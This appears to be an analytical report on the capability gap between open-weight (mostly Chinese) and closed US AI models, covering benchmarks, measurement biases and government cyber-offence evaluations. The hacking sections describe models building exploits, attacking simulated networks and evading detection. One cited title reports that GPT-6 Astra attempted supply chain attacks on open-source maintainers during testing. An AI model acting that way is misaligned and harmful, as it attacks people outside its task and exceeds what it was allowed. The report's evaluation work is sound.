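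*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. His assessment is close to what CAISI measured and also lends it some support.

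Political pressure may affect what the centre publishes more than how it calculates its results. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described an order to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. After that, the centre published its assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese models. By November it had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics cited in that article feared that the government might alter or mute the centre's findings.

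The most technical objection is that CAISI gave each domain the same weight, however many benchmarks it contained. Across the nine tests of V4 Pro, this gives the hacking challenges and ARC-AGI-2 a fifth of the weight each, and PortBench a tenth. These three tests have the widest gaps, and together they get half the weight. They would get a third if every benchmark counted equally.

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 14 percentage points in a simple average that weights each benchmark equally, and by 20 in one that weights each domain equally. CAISI's fitted scale is not a simple average, so these figures show only the direction of the effect of weighting. Weighting each benchmark equally isn't neutral either, because it would count school mathematics contests three times and hacking once.

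Eight months seems a fair estimate for V4 Pro. Epoch AI, which is independent of the government, reached nearly the same figure using different tests. The estimate suits a buyer who cares about hacking and unfamiliar puzzles as much as science and mathematics. DeepSeek's figure of two months is closer for exam-style questions alone.

### Why a gap of 3% can be a gap of many months

Reports of a much smaller gap usually give it as a percentage. According to China Daily, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March and called the gap "effectively closed". *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the preceding year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily put the gap at about 3% after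 DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

The 3% and eight-month figures can both be right. In CAISI's model, GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro on every task. That lead amounts to 43 percentage points on tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, but less than 3 on tasks it solves 97% of the time, because GPT-5.5 cannot score above 100%.

A percentage gap can therefore shrink even when nobody is catching up. If both countries' models improve at the same rate, always eight months apart, their scores on an unchanged test will converge as both approach 100%. This could explain some of the fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's figure if its tests have become easy for the leading models. But part of the fall probably reflects real progress, since Kimi K3 also cut the lag on the ECI.

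Percentages of a rating are even harder to interpret, because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary. V4 Pro's 800 points are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260, but if CAISI added 10,000 points to every model's score, V4 Pro would be only 4% behind and all of CAISI's predictions would stay the same. The same problem applies to the ECI, on which Kimi K2.6 was about 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro when its lag was five months.

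Even a true difference of 3 percentage points can matter a lot in long tasks. Suppose a job has 20 independent steps, and any mistake makes the whole job fail. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the job 54% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99.8% of the time completes it 96% of the time.

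## Public and private tests: a study of seventeen benchmarks

Open-weight models lagged by 8 to 10 months on tests with unpublished questions, or *private benchmarks*, and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. This roughly twofold difference is the main result of *How far behind are open models?* (2026), which Håvard Ihle, posting as @htihle, announced in late May.

### Starting and stopping the clock

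The study covers 17 benchmarks, 8 private and 9 public, and sets thresholds on each, usually every 5 percentage points. For each threshold, it measures the time from when the first closed model passes it to when the first open-weight model does. If the same two models are the first to pass several thresholds on one benchmark, they count once. This produced about 110 data points.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several thresholds before any other model. DeepSeek-R1 passed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, 130 days later, so each of those counts as a lag of 4.3 months. Raschka also puts R1 130 days behind, using a different measure.

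The study dates each lag by the open-weight release, an approach it calls the backward-looking perspective. Dating lags by the closed release instead would make the recent lag look too short, because the only recent closed releases that open-weight models have already matched are the ones they matched quickly.

Their method tends to give longer lags than Raschka's. A new open-weight model often passes several thresholds at once, and closed models may have passed the lowest of them long before. A reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning test, when the closed models just ahead of it were newer than that. The reply was that Kimi itself was less than ten months behind, but it was the first open-weight model to pass a threshold that a closed model had passed about ten months earlier. In the same exchange, the reader calculated that if DeepSeek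 V4 Pro officially scored about what CAISI measured, it would add some lags of five months and others of eight or nine. Only the five-month figure is close to V4 Pro's own backward-looking lag.

On both groups of tests, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. The groups have no benchmark in common, so the agreement is some evidence that the growth is real. But the mix of tests also changed, and some of the growth could come from newer tests that followers find harder. Old tests such as GSM8K (school mathematics) supply early data points, while ARC-AGI-2 and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics problems) date only from 2025.

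### Which way the biases push

The authors suspect that open-weight developers train more on public tests, either because they fail to filter the questions out of their training data (*contamination*) or because they practise on similar tasks. Either would make the lag measured on public tests too short. Gradient's *open vs closed model gap revisited* reports that Epoch AI has also noted that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks. This isn't really independent evidence, because almost all the data in the 17-benchmark study comes from Epoch AI's collection.

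The two groups also differ in what they test, not only in secrecy. All three benchmarks that the authors class as reasoning tests are private, and the private group also includes long software tasks and unusual machine-learning problems. Followers may simply be weaker at such work. CAISI's results for V4 Pro suggest this, since the model's worst score was on a public hacking test. A cleaner experiment would be to write one set of questions, publish half, and compare the lag on the two halves a year later.

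Several other biases make the private lag too long:

- **Hosting.** To keep their questions secret, the people who run WeirdML, FrontierMath and METR's tests send them to outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. These hosts sometimes run open-weight models with subtle faults, which lowers the scores.
- **Access to FrontierMath.** OpenAI paid for this benchmark and can see most of the problems. If that helped its models, they passed thresholds too early.
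- **Exposure of ARC questions.** When someone tests a closed model on ARC-AGI or ARC-AGI-2, the questions pass through its developer's own service. For open-weight models they go to an outside host, so a leak would mostly help closed developers.
- **Lucky first crossers.** The first model to pass a threshold has often had a good run by chance. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so the closed side gets more chances at an early fluke. (This affects public tests too.)

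FrontierMath and ARC, with two benchmarks each, make up half of the private group.

Missing models can make the measured lag too short or too long. It is too short if nobody tested the closed model that would have passed a threshold first, and too long if nobody tested the open-weight model that would have done so. The authors rejected data points where they thought a missing model would have changed the result significantly. For Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of expert questions, they had almost no scores for Chinese open-weight models, so they added five from public or self-reported sources. All the open-weight first crossings on that test come from those five. Developers tend to report scores obtained under favourable settings, so the added scores probably shorten the lag measured on public tests.

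Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 first decided which data points to accept. The authors overruled some of its rejections but none of its acceptances. Anthropic sells closed models, which could have biased Claude's decisions, but it is hard to say which way such a bias would have moved the result. The authors published the justifications with their code and data.

The known biases therefore mostly make the private figure too high and the public figure too low. A lag of six to eight months on tests of mixed subjects seems more likely than either end of the study's range. The authors believe only six of the 17 benchmarks have no self-reported scores and were run by one independent evaluator under comparable settings. Three are public (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS-AIME) and three are private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons). Comparing only those six would be more convincing but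 would leave few data points.

### Different tests for different periods

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis found the opposite trend, with followers catching up faster. It argues that a benchmark is useful only for the models of its time, so it used separate tests for three periods, which it calls early scaling, reasoning and agentic. For each period, it measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model's average test score. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning period and 4.8 months in the agentic period. SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with each period.

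The 8.5-month gap and the 17-benchmark study's 4.3-month gap both start with the release of o1-preview. R1 had passed o1-preview's level on some thresholds by January 2025, but it was still 12.1 points short on SemiAnalysis's average. DeepSeek's updated version, R1-0528, made up the difference in May.

The 4.8-month figure depends on the choice of Claude Opus 4.5 as the first model of the agentic period. SemiAnalysis chose it for its reliability, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, but GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to 6, well short of halving. By the time R1-0528 matched the first reasoning model, Google and OpenAI had released better ones.

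The mix of tests within a single period matters as much. In July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index by weight, and Dborin found that followers had gained most in coding. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks for K3 included 24 on vision and agent tasks and none on long documents. K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. This fits the longer lag on private tests, but OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Pro and had access to the problems, which could have contributed to the gap.

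A change of tests can also raise or lower the score of an unchanged model. Le Fil IA's *Kimi 3.1 Pro (104B actifs, 2,8T au total)* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by early December it scored 46 to 47, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. Newer closed models account for part of the wider gap, but they can't have lowered Kimi's own score.

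### The lag on long software tasks

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons on software tasks, most of which it keeps private. In June 2025 METR published results for DeepSeek and Qwen models alongside earlier ones for closed models:

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 11–40 |
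| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 29 minutes | 13–58 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 18–82 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (open)** | January 2025 | 27 minutes | 14–51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 54 minutes | 28–89 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | 46–169 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-0528 (open)** | May 2025 | 31 minutes | 13–64 |

The first closed model with a longer time horizon than R1 was the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 90 days earlier. For R1-0528, it was o1, released 174 days earlier. The lag nearly doubled in four months because DeepSeek's time horizon hardly changed while the longest time horizon among closed models more than doubled. METR tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and, according to a reader's comment on the 17-benchmark study, measured its time horizon at 58 minutes. That is just above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and well below o3's, which makes the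 lag almost seven months.

These lags agree with the study's finding that the gap has grown since R1, but the margins of error are wide and METR's test is one of the study's 17 benchmarks. METR also spent only about one working day getting the best performance out of each DeepSeek and Qwen model, less than it had spent on some earlier models. More effort might have raised their time horizons and shortened the lags.

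Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on trend lines that Mozilla fitted to METR's data. Mozilla campaigns for open models. In its trend lines, time horizons double every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The time horizon of closed models therefore grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, in 4.4 months. If the best closed model has a time horizon of 12 hours, the best open-weight model should have one of about 7 hours.

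METR's data gives little reason to expect open-weight models to catch up in less than a year, as they would at those two speeds. The time horizon of the open-weight models METR tested rose from 2 minutes for Qwen2-72B in June 2024 to 27 minutes for R1, doubling about every two months. From R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking, it doubled only about once in nine months. A single trend line through the whole series hides this slowdown.

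Newer measurements of open-weight models are scarce. The last open-weight model in the update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which runs to May 2026, is Kimi K2 Thinking. Before METR can test an open-weight model, it has to find a host that runs the model correctly and doesn't store the questions. Mozilla's open-weight trend line for September 2026 is therefore probably based on few recent results, if any.

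### Is the gap wider in real work?

The 17-benchmark study suggests that the gap in real work is larger than even the private tests show. Its reasons are that developers train on the kinds of task that make good benchmarks, which helps on private tests too, and that the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. The study calls all of this speculation.

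Experienced users mostly agree that followers' models are weaker in practice than their benchmark scores suggest. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's average, yet SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to products such as Claude Code, Claude's programming software, so their preference doesn't reflect the models alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind and probably six, and thought it would probably do better on benchmarks than in practice. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, found open-weight models less robust, especially with long inputs, and had to restart them more often. But he did not think they were a fundamentally different class of model, and he pointed to many obscure benchmarks on which they do unexpectedly well.

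Some tests built from professional work also show a wide gap. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%. The top six models were all closed, and the sixth, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, scored 10.1%, so the best open-weight model solved at most about half as many tasks as the leader. The true difference may be larger, because safety filters stopped some closed models from attempting certain tasks. The gap could still be short when measured in months, since the best score was only 12% when the test came out on 1 November.

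Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, another test of professional work. Elo ratings predict how often one side beats the other, and a 92-point lead means that Fable 5's work should win about 63% of direct comparisons with K3's.

Open-weight models can be widely used even if they lag far behind in ability, because people choose models on price as well as ability. Someone whose task needs only last year's level of ability loses nothing by using a follower's cheaper model. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, were open-weight, though OpenRouter carries only part of the market.

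Mozilla's developer survey is more informative about why people avoid open-weight models. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, but only 17% of respondents named poor model performance as a challenge, while 27% named infrastructure or computing costs and 23% named the complexity of running the models. The gap in ability was not the main obstacle for most of these developers. The survey is less informative about the hardest work, where a gap would matter most, because developers who need the strongest model may never have tried an open one.

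## Hacking ability: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the closed models

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. The same month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a working attack) in 41 tasks, while the leading American models produced 20 on average. These results are compatible because closed models had improved so sharply in April that a model a few months behind could still fail at tasks the leading models often completed.

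### Why hacking can lag more or less than everything else

An overall index averages over many abilities, so a model can be close to the frontier on average but far behind it in one field, sometimes because its developer intended this. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind overall when Moonshot released its weights. But ChinaTechNews.com staff (2026), in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, report that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want its published weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability. The 64-day figure is therefore almost useless for judging how far behind the model is in hacking.

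More often, the difference is a side effect of what a developer trained for. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 at hacking. GLM-5.2, by contrast, lagged less in hacking than it did overall, by about four months compared with six, according to CAISI's estimates.

Hacking also draws on at least two abilities that can develop separately. One is knowledge of security, which short problems test well. The other is carrying a plan through dozens of steps, which requires persistence, recovering from mistakes and remembering what has failed. A follower may have nearly caught up in security knowledge but still be far behind in carrying out long plans.

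### AISI's tasks and simulated networks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives separate results for short tasks and long attacks. The 70 short tasks span four levels of difficulty. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

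GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI chose the 70 tasks from a set of 96 to compare the results with older ones. When it used all 96 and a budget twenty times as large, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

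The long part takes place on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that experts build for a model to attack. AISI gives the most detail on "The Last Ones", a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier in hacking. V4 Pro must therefore lag by more than seven months on this network, although the upper end of AISI's headline range for the two models is seven months.

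AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the task results because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI did not tune its setup for each open-weight model, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

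The claim that the gap has narrowed depends on an older figure of 6 to 10 months, which comes from AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives no model-by-model results for those tests. On the short tasks, lags of four and five months are clearly below the old range. On the networks, GLM-5.2's lag falls within that range, and V4 Pro's may too. So there is reasonable evidence that the gap narrowed on short tasks, but little that it narrowed on long attacks.

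### Cheap runs and cheap successes

The open-weight models cost much less to run in these tests, at the prices their developers advertise:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network run of 100 million tokens | $85 | $46 | $85 | $1.19 |
| One short task that both models in the pair always solve | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much per task as Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro about 2% as much as Opus 4.5. AISI notes that it ran the open-weight models on other companies' servers, so its real costs may have differed.

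The task prices cover only tasks that both models solved every time, which are probably among the easiest. For harder tasks, the relevant measure is the cost per success. If a model is unable to get past step 11, repeating its $46 run will never complete the attack. The newest closed models can succeed at low cost even on a harder network than The Last Ones. The median successful run there cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The stronger GPT-6.2 Astra cost less because it finished in a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for its predecessor.

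### Kimi K3: partial progress and no full exploits

UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 one week after its release. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they called the results preliminary.

The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Its 41 tasks concern known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns partial credit for reaching milestones on the way to a full exploit, which would let an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models, which the assessment did not name, averaged 76.2%.

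All of Kimi's points came from partial progress. It completed no full exploits, and bad luck is unlikely to explain a difference of 0 versus 20. A model with a 7% chance of success on each task would fail all 41 only about one time in twenty. The Decoder raised distillation, which is training on a stronger model's outputs, as a possible reason for this uneven performance.

On The Last Ones, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, and 28.5 for the leading American models. If the steps are equally hard, Kimi closed about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models.

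The closed models in this comparison ran with their cyber safeguards switched off. Kimi ran as Moonshot supplied it, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores therefore compare what the models can do. The gap is smaller for ordinary customers, because the public versions of the closed models refuse or block much of this work.

The joint assessment does not convert its scores into a lag. AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public, and TechInformed reported that Moonshot published them. But AISI appears to have released no estimate since then of Kimi K3's lag in months, and no test of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 got further through the network than GLM-5.2, which had got as far as Opus 4.5, so Kimi K3's lag on that network was less than eight months.

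### One completed run in ten

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. Kimi K3, released 100 days later, completed the network in one of ten runs. Measured by first success, the lag was a little over three months, shorter than any figure in AISI's study.

Reliability gives a different picture:

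| Model | Completed runs of The Last Ones |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first reported result | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later reported result | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The two most reliable closed models in the joint assessment | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |

The first GPT-5.5 result comes from gentic.news. The later GPT-5.5 result and both Mythos Preview results come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

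Ten runs are too few to separate the models near the bottom of this table. Kimi K3 succeeded once and the first Mythos Preview three times, but if their true success rates were equal, chance would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. The best closed model succeeded seven times. If its true success rate were the same as Kimi's, a difference that large would arise only about 2% of the time, so Kimi was almost certainly less reliable.

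The date of a first success depends even more on luck. A model that succeeds in 5% of its runs on average has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs, and would almost certainly have one in a hundred. Testers who run each model more times will therefore tend to see a first success from a weaker model, and a lag measured between two first successes can compare a lucky model with an unlucky one.

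Small differences at each step also add up over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to get each one right 93% of the time to complete one run in ten, and 98.4% of the time to complete six in ten. The average step reached is therefore also useful, because it counts progress in unfinished runs.

Whether a 10% success rate is alarming depends on what happens after a failed attempt. In the simulation, an attacker could start again without consequences, but a failed attempt against a real company might alert the network's defenders. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems on its own, once someone gives it initial access and tells it to attack.

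The security company Irregular found a similar pattern on its own tests, reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi was substantially more reliable over long attacks than GLM-5.2, which had solved no challenges in one of the company's test suites. Kimi made progress on FrontierCyber, Irregular's hardest set, but had no verified solution.

### GLM-5.3: four months at launch, six to seven by October

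Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 by mid-August 2026, and it soon became the strongest open-weight model in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares it with closed models on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a version of the capabilities index that uses cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI gives these scores:

| Model | Available from | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
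| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| **GLM-5.3 (open)** | August 2026 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 171 |

Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months and AISI's estimate of four months for GLM-5.2 are counted from different points. AISI counted back from the release of the open-weight model. Epoch AI's figure is consistent only with counting back from October, more than two months after GLM-5.3 came out. Counted from GLM-5.3's release, the lag is a little over four months, because Mythos Preview, the first of these closed models to score at least 160, appeared about 131 days earlier. If Mythos Preview is excluded because the public could not use it, the count starts with GPT-5.5 and the lag is slightly under four months.

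Without an allowance for ties, the average overall lag that Epoch AI measured for early 2026 was also about six months, so the Cyber ECI does not show that followers are further behind in hacking than in general.

Epoch AI warns that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests. But errors of a few points matter less here than on the flat stretch of the overall index in autumn 2025, because the frontier among the models in the table rose from 157 to 165 in about a month. Any score from 158 to 165 would match GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview.

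The choice of tests matters more. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the new model from Z.ai (Zhipu in Chinese) scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. This put an open-weight model in the lead on that test. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's result but well below the average of the leading American models in July. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) also mentions weaker results than Western models on other security and coding tests.

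Those scores came out with Z.ai's launch. Outside testers confirmed the improvement, though they differed on how close it brought GLM-5.3 to the leaders. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Anthropic sells a competing product and has argued that such models are dangerous, so it had some interest in a high estimate. But Nathan Lambert, who has criticised what he calls exaggerated fears about open-weight models, accepted in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold. He disputed only how much harm would follow.

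Irregular's assessment was less favorable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders. The "at least once" measure again requires only one success per scenario, so the model may have completed those three only occasionally.

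### Did the closed models jump ahead after April?

The closed models' hacking ability jumped in April on every measure that covers the period. Gentic.news reports that GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%. OpenAI's score rose 19 points in seven weeks. AISI ranks the April advances among the largest it has seen since testing began in 2023, but cautioned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

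In July it was possible to think that they would not. Kimi K3 was well short of the new level on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before the jump. GLM-5.3 then reached roughly the April level in August. Arranged by launch date, with each lag measured at launch, the estimates look like this:

| Open-weight model | Measure | Lag at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | 6–10 months |
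| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | The Last Ones, progress | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | The Last Ones, progress | almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The Last Ones, first completed run | 3.3 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyber ECI | 4.3 months |

The rows use different measures, so they do not form a trend line, but nothing in them suggests that the lag grew after April. Most likely, followers reached the April level about as quickly as they had reached earlier ones, even though it was much higher. The score gap in July was wide because frontier scores had just risen steeply and Kimi K3 was still below the new level.

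By the autumn, closed models had improved again. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model scored 100% on the public ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws are probably harder for the model because the older ones may have appeared in its training data. A fair comparison with GLM-5.3 would need both models' scores on the rebuilt test.

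AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a clearer advance. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network to date, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that network, no route that the designers left open on purpose. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The 12 successes are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would solve it in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time.

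The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was probably more gradual than "never" to "always" suggests, because a network that a model must solve completely makes gradual improvement look sudden. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, scores rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and using flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy had no active defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

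AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so how far other developers lag on it is unknown. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open-weight developers again take about four months to catch up, one of them will reach its level around January 2027. Moonshot's decision to hold back hacking ability makes a Kimi model less likely to be the first.

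## The leading companies compared with each other, and their unreleased models

The lead on the ECI changed hands five times between August 2025 and November 2026, always among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. By late November OpenAI and Anthropic were level. Meta and xAI, the other large American developers of closed models, were about six months behind in August 2026, slightly further behind than the best Chinese developer.

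These comparisons cover only released models. Companies often have a new model for weeks or months before customers can use it, so the comparisons may leave out the strongest model in existence.

### Five changes of lead in fifteen months

OpenAI had led since it released o3 in April 2025, and GPT-5 extended that lead. The table lists how long each company led, including the time after it beat its own record with a later model. The rows down to Claude Fable 5 use the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, and the last two rows use its scores from October and November.

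| Model | Company | Release | ECI | Points above best rival | Time in the lead | Chance it was really better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | already ahead | 103 days | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 23 days | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 180 days | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 86 days | 61% |
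| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 169 | 3 | 67 days, partly shared | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 5 | at most 8 days | |

OpenAI held or shared the lead for about three quarters of the period, Anthropic for a fifth and Google for 23 days.

The 99% is Epoch AI's own figure. The other three percentages are rough calculations from its 90% intervals, and they assume that the two models' errors are independent and follow a bell curve. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.77 points above OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. The intervals imply standard errors of about 1.15 and 1.09 points, which combine to √(1.15² + 1.09²) = 1.58. The difference is therefore 1.75 standard errors, which gives a 96% chance that the true difference is above zero. The three calculated percentages are probably a little low, because models' errors tend to rise and fall together.

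Measurement error alone could easily explain Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro. Their intervals almost coincide, at 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. At launch, the news site ProPakistani reported a one-point margin and described it as Anthropic's first lead on the index since 2024. GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is more likely than not to be real, but it would fail a 95% test. The other three changes seem secure. Epoch AI's 99% figure applies to a three-point difference, so Fable 5.2's five-point lead was very probably real too.

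Two further changes of lead disappeared when Epoch AI re-estimated its scores. In the May data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, taking the lead from GPT-5.3 Codex on 19 February 2026 and losing it to GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks later. By September, Gemini's score had fallen to 154.6, below several models that were already out when it was released, so on the newer figures it never led. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, and its *Epoch Capabilities Index* warns that a model's score can shift even if its own test results have not changed.

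Release timing can also hide how close the lead came to changing hands. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. On the May scores, Opus 4.6 was a point above the previous record, so Anthropic would have taken the lead if OpenAI had waited, but on the September scores it was a tenth of a point below that record.

The top of the ranking was most crowded in October, when three companies had models within three points of one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, GPT-6.1 Sol 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon 166. In November Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which gives the probability that one model is better than another, and put the chance that Astra was more capable than Opus 5.5 at 72%.

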